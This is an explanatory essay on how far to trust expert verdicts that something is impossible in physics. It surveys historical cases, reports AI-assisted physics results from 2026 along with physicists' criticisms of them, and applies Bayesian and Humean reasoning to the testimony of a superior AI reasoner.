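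Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, argue that no-go theorems are tools for building better theories. They compare a theorem's assumptions to the dials of a combination lock; the theorem shows only that one combination fails. Haag's theorem showed that a standard method for calculating particle collisions was logically flawed, and physicists could respond by changing one assumption and developing sounder methods. They treat Bell's theorem as different because most people regard its assumptions as much harder to give up.

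Theorists have since made Bell's conclusion harder to avoid. Del Santo and Gisin describe an arrangement of three experimenters in which each pair shares a source of particles and each experimenter always makes the same measurement, so no free choice is involved. Local hidden variables still cannot reproduce certain quantum correlations if the three sources are independent. A sceptic can still reject the conclusion by denying that the sources are independent, but denying free choice alone is no longer enough.

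### Flight and atomic energy

Verdicts that something is impossible in practice have often failed because experts considered too few methods. Birds had already shown that no law of nature rules out flight, but in 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry a person would need some new metal or new force. He pointed out that doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times heavier but gives it only four times the wing area. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can compensate by flying about 1.4 times faster. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers flew for 59 seconds with a light petrol engine.

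In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he had in mind, which was to fire protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed the nuclei, so the process used more energy than it released.

Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and within weeks had worked out another method by reasoning. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of those could break up another nucleus, and the number would double at every step. Eighty doublings would split about half a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, and his own tests failed to find one. It took five years of experiments before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei could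 split. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor four years later.

### Challenges to well-tested laws

Attempts to break well-tested laws have a far worse record. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion in 1775, and none has worked since.

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a speed about one part in 40,000 faster than light. Many physicists doubted it, partly because of a stellar explosion seen in 1987, about 168,000 light years away. If neutrinos from the explosion had travelled at the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived four years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison was not conclusive. In 2012 the team found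 a badly connected optical fibre in its timing system, and new measurements agreed with the speed of light.

The EmDrive was a closed metal cone filled with microwaves. Its inventor, Roger Shawyer, claimed it produced thrust without expelling anything, which would violate the conservation of momentum. In 2016 a NASA group reported 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, about 360 times the thrust of a light beam of the same power. Martin Tajmar's group in Dresden then found that heat and stray magnetic forces could imitate the effect. After correcting for these in 2021, the group measured no thrust.

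A law can still fail under conditions where it hasn't been tested. Until 1956 most physicists believed that nature treats left and right alike, a principle called parity conservation. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang then reviewed the evidence and noticed that nobody had tested the principle for the weak force, which causes beta decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested it with very cold radioactive cobalt and found that it failed. Lee and Yang found the gap by reading existing papers, which a superhuman AI could do very thoroughly, but they could not tell from those papers what Wu would find.

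### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Some verdicts have been neither confirmed nor overturned. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler proposed assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that they could not work. To control a reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and there isn't room for that many "fingers". He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving.

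In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers and that ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in living cells, already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water, where many of the materials Drexler hoped to make could not form. Drexler said that his machines would work without water and control reactions by positioning molecules mechanically.

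Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about whether mechanical positioning could control enough different reactions reliably to make a general-purpose molecular assembler. Researchers have since used the tip of a microscope to move single silicon atoms and built a molecular machine that joins a few amino acids in order. These results show that some controlled assembly is possible, but neither device comes close to a general-purpose assembler. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions or the error rates of such systems, and it called for experiments. Smalley had identified serious difficulties, but neither he nor Drexler had shown whether an assembler could work.

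### The verdicts nobody counts

We can't estimate from these cases how often experts are wrong, because people remember overturned verdicts much better than correct ones. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, collected his cases for a chapter about experts' mistakes. If experts had issued 1,000 verdicts and 20 had failed, a history that described all 20 failures and five of the successes would suggest an error rate of 80 percent instead of 2 percent. Nobody has a complete list of verdicts from which to calculate the actual error rate.

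There is also a bias in the other direction. Dardashti notes that von Neumann's proof and the Coleman–Mandula theorem both stopped research that might have exposed their limits. Other mistaken verdicts may survive because nobody is looking for the error. This is less likely for perpetual motion, since inventors have had strong reasons to keep trying.

Sorting the cases by kind helps, but it can mislead if done after the results are known. Someone could easily protect the record of well-tested laws by removing parity from the list once it had failed. It is fairer to ask before the experiment whether anyone has tested the law under the relevant conditions. Lee and Yang asked this about parity and found that nobody had. For neutrinos, by contrast, the 1987 observations already gave physicists some reason to doubt OPERA's result.

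### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for how far to trust an expert's argument that something is very unlikely or impossible. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The first term is the chance that the argument is sound and the event still happens, and the second is the chance that the argument is flawed and the event happens. In their example, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report's figure were zero, meaning that the catastrophe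 was impossible, the first term would be zero, but the total would still be one in a million.

Both numbers in the second term are hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate may be lower in physics, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are riskier, since an argument with 30 steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of error, has a total risk of about 0.3 percent. The chance that the event happens if the argument fails is even harder to judge, partly because it may depend on theories nobody has yet conceived.

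An argument can fail in its calculations, in its model of the situation or in the theory behind it. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory because they attribute the error to radioactivity, a source of heat then unknown. But Kelvin had also assumed that heat moves through the Earth only as it does through solid rock. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be much older if its interior were partly fluid. Perry found this serious fault in the model by reasoning alone, before anyone knew about radioactivity.

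Independent arguments reduce the risk that a verdict of impossibility is wrong. If each of three arguments has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. Physicists can be extremely confident that perpetual motion is impossible because they have measured energy in engines, chemical reactions and particle collisions by very different methods. Three proofs that shared von Neumann's assumption about averages would not have justified the same confidence, because one mistake would have undermined all three.

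## Results AI systems have derived against physicists' expectations

Von Neumann's proof misled physicists for decades because almost nobody checked whether its assumptions always held. In February 2026, physicists working with OpenAI's models published an exception to another argument that textbooks had treated as final. More ambitious results on the mathematical foundations of particle physics and on quantum gravity followed in the autumn.

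### A gluon amplitude that textbooks set to zero

Gluons are particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when gluons collide, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, a complex number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome. The amplitude depends on each gluon's momentum and helicity, which is positive if the gluon's spin points in its direction of motion and negative if it points the opposite way.

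The standard way to calculate a scattering amplitude is to add up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way for the particles to interact. The diagrams without closed loops give the tree-level amplitude, the simplest approximation. The number of these diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, but their sum is often surprisingly simple. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula for any number of gluons when exactly two have negative helicity.

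If only one gluon has negative helicity, the textbook answer is zero. The argument uses a notation in which the momentum of gluon i is the product of two pairs of numbers, |i⟩ and |i]. After rescaling, |i⟩ is (1, zᵢ) and |i] is ωᵢ(1, z̃ᵢ), where ωᵢ plays the part of an energy. Two brackets then measure how much a pair of gluons differ: ⟨ij⟩ = zᵢ − zⱼ and [ij] = ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ). Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, set out the argument before showing where it fails:

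1. Every gluon has a polarization vector, which describes how its field oscillates. Each term in the amplitude multiplies these vectors by one another or by momenta.
2. The vectors depend on a reference |r⟩, which anyone can choose freely because it drops out of the final answer. If gluon 1 has the negative helicity, choosing |r⟩ = |1⟩ makes the product of any two polarization vectors zero.
3. A non-zero term therefore has to pair each of the n vectors with a momentum.
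4. Momenta enter only where lines meet in a diagram, and a tree diagram for n gluons supplies at most n − 2 of them.
5. Every term is at least two momenta short, so the amplitude is zero.

With two negative-helicity gluons, one pair of polarization vectors can have a nonzero dot product. The remaining n − 2 vectors can then each contract with one of the n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude does not vanish.

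The loophole is in step 2. The polarization vector of each positive gluon a has ⟨ra⟩ in its denominator, and choosing |r⟩ = |1⟩ turns this into ⟨1a⟩. If ⟨1a⟩ = 0, that choice would mean dividing by zero, so it isn't allowed and the rest of the argument fails. Guevara and colleagues call the case in which every ⟨ij⟩ is zero "half-collinear", because the z's all coincide while the z̃'s can still differ.

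Gluons in the real world cannot be half-collinear. For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, z̃ᵢ is the complex conjugate of zᵢ, so if the z's are equal, the z̃'s are too, and the gluons all travel in the same direction. The half-collinear case requires complex momenta or Klein space, a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space.

There the amplitude is built entirely from signs, once the factors that enforce the alignment have been set aside. Let s(i, j) be +1 or −1 according to the sign of [ij]. For three gluons the amplitude is

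A = s(1, 2),

and for four it is

A = ½[s(2, 3) s(4, 1) + s(1, 2) s(3, 4)],

which can only be 1, 0 or −1. Five gluons take eight terms and six take 32. However, if the negative gluon comes in and all the others go out, one short formula covers every number of gluons. It is the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of the factors

½[s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2+…+m)],

where 2+…+m stands for the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Each factor is 1, 0 or −1, so the amplitude vanishes whenever the two signs in any factor disagree. Six gluons need four factors instead of 32 terms.

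According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the human authors worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand, so they already knew about the loophole. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions, spotted the pattern and proposed the general formula. An internal version of the model then took about 12 hours to reach the same formula and prove it.

Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger, one of the paper's authors, had stalled on the problem and took it to OpenAI at the invitation of Alex Lupsasca, a former student who had joined the company. Neither expected a breakthrough. The group then spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up. Strominger said they might have found a clever trick the next day, or might never have solved it.

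Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist who had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years, told OpenAI that the example seemed especially well suited to AI. He had long thought computers might automate the fiddly work of finding a simple formula behind a complicated one. The models did this kind of work when they found and proved a pattern that good physicists had failed to find, but people had already decided that the textbook answer was worth questioning.

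The new amplitudes follow from the same equations as the old ones, so the laws governing gluons are unchanged. The textbook argument also remains correct for gluons whose momenta have no special alignment. Physicists were wrong to expect the amplitude to be zero everywhere, because the argument's assumption about alignment does not always hold. They had a clue, since they knew that the amplitude for three gluons is non-zero in exactly the alignment where that assumption fails.

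No collider could detect the effect, but it might solve a theoretical puzzle. In self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory of gluons, the tree amplitudes ought to contain the same information as the solutions of the classical equations. Those solutions are varied, yet physicists had thought that almost all the amplitudes were zero. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the amplitudes they found could supply the missing information.

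### The same loophole for gravitons

Textbooks apply a similar argument to gravitons, and it fails in the same place. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found that the amplitude for four gravitons is

M = ½(|[12][34]| + |[13][24]| + |[14][23]|),

where the vertical bars mean the size of a number without its sign. For five gravitons the general expression has 44 terms, but in a restricted region, again with one particle coming in, it shrinks to

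M = ([21] + [31] + [41]) ([32] + [42]) [43].

The models did more of the work on the second paper. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) says the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the corresponding result in gravity. The model solved the problem with the directed matrix-tree theorem, which converts a sum over branching networks into a single determinant, and wrote a good first draft of the paper. The technology publication Latent Space reports that the model produced 110 pages in about a day. Most of the time between the two papers went into checking the result and writing it up.

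As with gluons, only an assumption about alignment failed. The speed of the follow-up matters more for the wider question, because it shows that once people had found the gap in one argument, a model could extend the idea to a related argument almost at once. A better reasoner might do this for every proof in physics that relies on a similar assumption. It would still have to find the first gap, and these papers are not evidence that GPT-5.2 could have found it.

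### The Standard Model on a lattice

Physicists usually calculate with the Standard Model by treating the forces between particles as small corrections. This method works extremely well, but it does not define the theory exactly. For the strong force they have a better method, lattice gauge theory, which replaces continuous spacetime with a grid of points. They have struggled to apply it to the weak force because that force is chiral, meaning that it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed matter particles.

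The simplest equation for a massless particle produces extra particles when it is put on a grid. It contains sin(ap)/a, where a is the grid spacing, in place of the momentum p in the continuous equation. A particle appears wherever this expression is zero, which happens at p = 0 but also at p = π/a. Each of the four dimensions has these two zeros, so the grid holds 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one. Kenneth Wilson got rid of the other 15 by adding a term proportional to (1 − cos ap)/a. This expression is zero at p = 0 and 2/a at p = π/a, so the unwanted particles become very heavy. But his term mixes left-handed and right-handed particles, which a chiral theory has to keep apart.

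In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that this was not just bad luck. Their no-go theorem concerns the operator D that describes how a matter particle moves on the lattice. As Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, summarises it, an operator that meets modest conditions, such as not linking distant points too strongly, cannot do all of the following:

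- behave correctly at distances much longer than the grid spacing
- avoid extra particles
- satisfy γ₅D + Dγ₅ = 0, where γ₅ is the matrix that distinguishes left-handed from right-handed particles.

The way around the theorem is to relax the last condition. In 1982 Paul Ginsparg and Wilson proposed

γ₅D + Dγ₅ = aDγ₅D,

whose right-hand side disappears as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. Herbert Neuberger later wrote down an operator that satisfies this equation without extra particles. Martin Lüscher then noticed that the operator keeps left and right exactly apart even on a coarse grid, as long as physicists replace γ₅ in some places with γ₅(1 − aD). The theorem is still true, but its authors had used too narrow a definition of keeping left and right apart.

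Lüscher's solution created another difficulty. The modified matrix depends on the surrounding force field, so the set of states that count as left-handed changes with the field. A quantum calculation adds up contributions from all these states, and each set has an undetermined phase, an angle that affects how the contributions combine. Physicists have to fix these angles consistently for every possible field. In 1998 Lüscher did this for forces similar to electromagnetism. His method gradually reduces the field to zero, a step that can fail for the weak and strong forces because their carriers act on one another.

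Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who also works at OpenAI, found another route with GPT-6 Astra. Instead of shrinking the field, the proof compares the original lattice with finer and finer ones. If φ₀ is the phase on the original lattice, φ₁ the phase on the next finer one, and so on, then

(φ₀ − φ₁) + (φ₁ − φ₂) + … + (φₙ₋₁ − φₙ) = φ₀ − φₙ.

The intermediate phases cancel, and φₙ tends to zero as the lattice gets finer, so the sum gives the phase the original lattice needs.

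The sum converges only because the particles' charges balance. In the simplest form of this balance, which Lüscher's earlier result required, the cubes of the charges add up to zero. One family of Standard Model particles meets this condition for a charge called hypercharge. In units of one sixth, six of the family's 15 particle states have charge 1, three have −4, three have 2, two have −3 and one has 6. The cubes add up to 6 − 192 + 24 − 54 + 216 = 0.

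Craig calls Astra "essential to this result". He proposed extending Lüscher's work by refining the lattice, and after several rounds with Astra and outside experts they reached a proof in which Astra took the lead. Astra also translated the mathematics into Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, and Lean accepted all of it. Craig warns that a physics argument can go wrong in many ways even when its conclusion follows from its assumptions, so he also tested a two-dimensional version and built the phases a second way, which gave an equivalent result.

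Stronger support came from outside in November, when Edward Witten, one of the world's leading theoretical physicists, wrote that Craig had overcome the difficulties. *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (Witten, 2026) also describes a simpler method, which another physicist, Hsu, had found independently. It fills in the force field smoothly between the grid points and lets the matter particles move through continuous space. Because they are never on the grid, no extra matter particles appear. The method works for every set of particles whose charges balance in the required way.

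For now, these are solutions only in principle. Computers normally simulate lattice theories by sampling field configurations at random according to their probabilities. Witten explains that this fails for chiral theories because the numbers that should serve as probabilities aren't all positive. Craig adds that nobody has yet shown what happens to the full theory as the lattice spacing goes to zero.

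Physicists had found a way around the assumption in the Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem decades before AI was involved. In 2026 the remaining difficulty was that nobody knew a method, as with detecting single gravitons. Witten notes that several physicists had earlier made proposals roughly like his. Human experts might therefore have found a method without Astra, though nobody had done so since Lüscher's result.

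### Yang–Mills theory and the Millennium Prize

Gluons and the carriers of the weak force both obey Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations from the 1950s. Its predictions match experiments so well that, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, many physicists assume it is sound. Mathematicians want a proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for one. The proof must show that the theory exists (it makes exact mathematical sense in infinite four-dimensional space) and that it has a mass gap (its lightest particle has a mass above zero).

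On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit, gives the company's timetable. The model produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September, and the Lean version was finished on 16 October. OpenAI then asked five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, to examine the work before its release.

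They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines of code, stated the right problem. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page proof. The proof leaves the mass gap open. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, it also doesn't show that the theory is unique in infinite space, so different ways of enlarging a finite region might lead to different results.

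This proof confirmed what physicists already believed about Yang–Mills theory. If it contradicted any expectation, it was about how hard the mathematics would be. In their essay on the prize problem, Witten and Arthur Jaffe wrote that existing methods did not suggest how to get from a finite space to an infinite one. Even so, the proof did not astonish Witten. It builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no such starting point for the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

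Woit is much more critical. When the committee released the manuscript in late November, he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had not solved half of the prize problem. He had earlier wondered what it means for the theory to exist in infinite space if the proof shows too little about the theory to settle the mass gap. The committee judged that the proof does meet the existence requirement. Its members include Jaffe, who helped write the official description of the problem.

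His other complaint is about a later part of the manuscript, which covers a theory with chiral particles. OpenAI had called this theory a "unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit objects that it has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the Standard Model, and no way for its large symmetry to break down into the separate forces that experimenters observe. If he is right, the theory does not describe our world, even if its mathematics is flawless. Lean can verify that a theory is consistent, but it cannot check whether the theory matches observations.

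### A proposal for quantum gravity

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) makes the boldest of these claims. It proposes a quantum version of general relativity for empty spacetime. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens.

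The usual approach to quantum gravity starts with a fixed spacetime and treats gravitons as small ripples in it. The calculation expands the answer in powers of Newton's constant G, and its terms contain infinities that physicists cannot remove. Many took this as a sign that gravity needs a new ingredient, such as the strings of string theory.

Chandrasekaran avoids the fixed background by working with a causal diamond, the region that light from one event can reach and from which light can still reach a later event. He proceeds as follows:

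1. Solve the classical equations that restrict the gravitational field on the diamond's boundary, which consists of paths of light. This leaves only the quantities that are free to vary.
2. Turn these quantities into quantum operators.
3. Join neighbouring diamonds by matching their boundaries and adding up all the states they could share.

He reports that every such sum is finite. As a test, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and disappear, and gets a finite answer. If he expands in powers of G first, the same calculation gives infinity. A much simpler integral shows how the expansion can make a finite quantity look infinite. The integral of 1/[k(1 + Gk)] from k = 1 to infinity is ln(1 + 1/G), which is about 4.6 when G is 0.01. But the first term of its expansion in powers of G is the integral of 1/k, which is infinite.

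He also derives Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking's formula for the entropy of a black hole, a small correction to it that Ashoke Sen had found by another method, and Einstein's equations as a low-energy approximation. A successful theory would have to reproduce all these results, but they can't single out the right theory, because string theory also reproduces general relativity at long distances. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so the entropy results have been checked only against other theoretical work.

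If the proposal is correct, it overturns only the expectation that general relativity needs a new ingredient before it can become a quantum theory. It breaks no law and contradicts no theorem, and the infinities that physicists found in the expansion remain. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the achievement in similar terms, praising people who keep working on things that others don't think are possible.

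Other physicists were far less impressed. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim, of University College London, said the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He had also asked another AI model, Claude, to review the paper, and it listed more than ten faults. Xataka points out that Oppenheim has a rival theory, which is a reason to examine his objections carefully but not to dismiss them.

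The most specific criticisms appear in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), which summarises a technical review without naming its author. In general relativity, the laws must not depend on the choice of coordinates. The reviewer says that Chandrasekaran assumes this property as an axiom of his quantum theory without proving that any consistent theory satisfies all the axioms together. The reviewer also says that Chandrasekaran has not shown that his way of solving the classical equations leads to only one quantum theory. If either criticism is right, the finite answers might not belong to a theory of gravity. Xataka adds that one step in the argument for the states inside a diamond is, by the paper's own account, only heuristic.

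Woit dismissed the paper as a waste of time. When a reader of his blog objected that it seemed clearly written, he replied that he had seen thousands of papers make similar claims about quantum gravity in his long career, and none had worked out. That record is a good reason to doubt the paper's claims before reading it, but it does not identify a mistake in the paper. He also argued that a mathematics paper with a Lean proof of something new is at least guaranteed to contain something worthwhile, but a physics proposal written with AI is not.

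Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, took a milder view. He said the paper contains an enormous amount of material that would have taken years to produce before AI. If a physicist and a model can produce such a proposal in months, experts will have many more proposals to examine, and good style and correct-looking calculations will be weaker signs of quality.

Rzeczpospolita quotes no reply from Chandrasekaran. In October, he said of other work he had done with AI that once a result goes beyond mathematics that formal tools can verify, people have to judge whether it is legitimate or relevant. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist in Johannesburg, makes a similar point in Head Topics, where he says that the Yang–Mills model had a fixed target and clear criteria for success, but that in quantum gravity someone first has to choose the right physical principles.

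Experimenters cannot yet make that choice for them. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained that the paper contains no testable hypothesis, and Xataka agrees that it offers nothing to measure at present. Theorists could still reject it by showing that it is inconsistent. If they found it consistent, it would join string theory and loop quantum gravity as a candidate.

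## How much weight a superior reasoner's verdict deserves, imagined or real

Physicists can read Chandrasekaran's paper and judge the proposal, but arguments about superintelligence often appeal to a verdict that nobody can examine, because the machine that would give it does not exist. One side predicts that a superior reasoner asked to build a faster-than-light transmitter would explain that it is impossible, and the other predicts that it would find a way.

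### Verdicts nobody has heard

Neither prediction can support a view about what is possible. The reason is a rule of probability theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before you look at some evidence, list the credences you might have afterwards and average them, weighting each by how likely you are to end up with it. The average must equal the credence you have now. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

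P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E).

The first term is the chance that H is true and E turns up, and the second is the chance that H is true and E does not. These are the only two ways H can be true.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. If a good life makes it more likely that a woman is a witch, a bad life has to make it less likely.

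Suppose a physicist is 99 percent confident in some constraint, and a superior reasoner is right 99.9 percent of the time, whether the constraint is true or false.

1. The reasoner will say "impossible" with probability 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.989.
2. If it does, the physicist's credence in the constraint should rise to about 0.99999.
3. If it says "possible", which has a probability of about 0.011, the credence should fall to about 0.09.
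4. The average is 0.989 × 0.99999 + 0.011 × 0.09, which is 0.99 again.

The physicist is right to expect the answer "impossible", at odds of about 90 to 1, but that expectation comes entirely from starting with a credence of 0.99 in the constraint. Someone who started with a credence of 0.10 would expect the answer "possible" about 90 percent of the time, and would be equally justified in saying that the machine would find a way. If the two exchanged predictions, each would learn only what the other already believed about the constraint.

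A real answer would be useful even though nobody can expect it to raise or lower their credence on average. Yudkowsky points out that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other. Here, the answer would probably raise a physicist's credence in the constraint by less than 0.01, with a small chance of lowering it by about 0.9. A physicist who relies on the constraint now has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, while one who waited for the reasoner's answer and followed it would have a 0.1 percent chance.

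Real people don't always keep their credences consistent, and imagining a cleverer critic might make a physicist notice an assumption that nobody has checked. That could be a good reason to change a credence, but the reason would be the unchecked assumption, which the physicist could explain to colleagues without mentioning an AI.

Some people assume that a machine could do something because it would be so intelligent, without asking whether it can be done at all. The reply "It would just explain that it is impossible" corrects this common mistake. The sober thinkers in Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten were right to object to it, since being able to reason doesn't imply being able to break the laws of physics. But this is true whatever those laws are, so it can't help anyone decide whether a particular verdict of impossibility is correct.

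### Hume and a real verdict

If a real superior reasoner said that the experts were wrong, its answer would be evidence, as a kind of testimony. Philosophers have long argued about how much testimony can count against a law of nature. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. All the experience that supports the law counts against any report that it failed. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

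According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on miracles, the odds on a claim after hearing testimony equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here, the ratio is the probability that the reasoner would say an expert verdict is wrong if it is wrong, divided by the probability that it would say so if the verdict is right. For a reasoner that is right 99.9 percent of the time, this is 0.999/0.001, or about 1,000.

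Suppose a physicist gives one chance in a billion that a well-tested law fails within its tested regime, and the reasoner then says that it does. If this answer multiplies the odds by 1,000, the chance rises to about one in a million, so the reasoner has still almost certainly made a mistake. Now suppose the physicist gives a 5 percent chance that a no-go theorem has a loophole, and the reasoner says, with equal reliability, that it has one. The odds rise from 1:19 to 1,000:19, so the chance of a loophole is now about 98 percent.

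Many people find the first result hard to accept. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, gives a medical version. Fred tests positive for a condition that affects one person in a million, and the test is right 99.9 percent of the time. If a billion people took the test, it would correctly identify 999 of the thousand who have the condition and wrongly flag 999,999 who don't, so Fred's chance of having it is only 1 in 1,002. People who ignore how rare the condition is commit what psychologists call the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with anticipating its discovery by more than two centuries.

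Millican rejects some readers' view that Hume thought experience makes a law completely certain, and quotes a 1761 letter in which Hume wrote that a stronger proof can overcome a weaker one. If a law were completely certain, the chance of its failing would be zero, and no likelihood ratio could raise it. The philosopher John Earman, in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, finds that probability theory clarifies Hume's argument but does not support the claim that testimony can never make a miracle credible. For example, a likelihood ratio of a billion would raise the physicist's one chance in a billion to about even. But to be reasonably sure that a reasoner makes fewer than one such mistake in a billion answers, people would have to check about three billion answers and find no mistakes.

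Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. He thought the prince was right to demand strong testimony, but he did not count frost as a miracle. People in Sumatra had never seen water during a Russian winter, so they could not be sure what it would do there. Similarly, before Wu's experiment, physicists had not tested whether parity held in beta decay. If a physicist gives a law a 1 percent chance of failing in untested conditions, evidence of a failure with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises that chance to about 91 percent.

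Hume's maxim goes wrong in some ordinary cases. In 1967 BBC radio reported that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Millican assumes a high error rate of one such announcement in 20. On that assumption, a mistake was far more probable than this exact result, yet listeners were right to believe the report, because a mistaken announcer would hardly ever have made this particular mistake. Millican therefore proposes comparing the probability of the event with the probability of getting that particular report if the event did not happen.

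Under his revision, it matters how people put the question. Suppose they ask a reasoner to go through 1,000 laws and name one that fails. If it still gets one answer in a thousand wrong, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the list, the chance of its wrongly naming any particular law is one in a million. The likelihood ratio is then about a million, which would raise the probability that the named law fails from one in a billion to about one in a thousand. But mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. Millican points out that someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight may be much more likely to mistake a log for a monster than a monster for a log. Similarly, a model that has read a great deal about perpetual motion might wrongly name conservation of energy more often than some obscure law.

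### Agreement and independence

Language models learn from what people have written, including experts' verdicts of impossibility. At a physics conference in March 2026, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that they "generate the consensus response to hard questions". Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports that Ginsberg thought the best physicists give answers that differ from the consensus, and that AI can't. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who spoke at the same session, expected models to surpass human intelligence within five years. Ginsberg's claim was too strong, since an AI disproved Erdős's conjecture two months later. But a tendency to repeat the consensus would still affect how much weight a model's answer deserves.

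Suppose a model answers "impossible", as the experts do, in 90 percent of the cases where a loophole exists, and wrongly reports a loophole in 0.1 percent of the cases where none does. An answer of "impossible" lowers a 5 percent chance of a loophole only to 4.5 percent, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway. An answer of "possible" has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the chance to 84 percent. If a model habitually agrees with experts, its agreement is therefore almost worthless as evidence, but its disagreement can still be strong evidence, provided it did not copy the dissenting answer from another text.

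The natural remedy is to ask several reasoners, but this helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. The mathematician Charles Babbage argued in 1837 that if witnesses are independent and tell the truth more often than not, enough of them can establish any miracle. Three independent reasoners, each with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, would have a combined ratio of a billion, which would raise the chance that a well-tested law fails from one in a billion to about even. But if the other two each have an even chance of repeating the first one's mistake when it is wrong, each of them only doubles the odds. The combined ratio is then 4,000, and the chance that the law fails is about four in a million.

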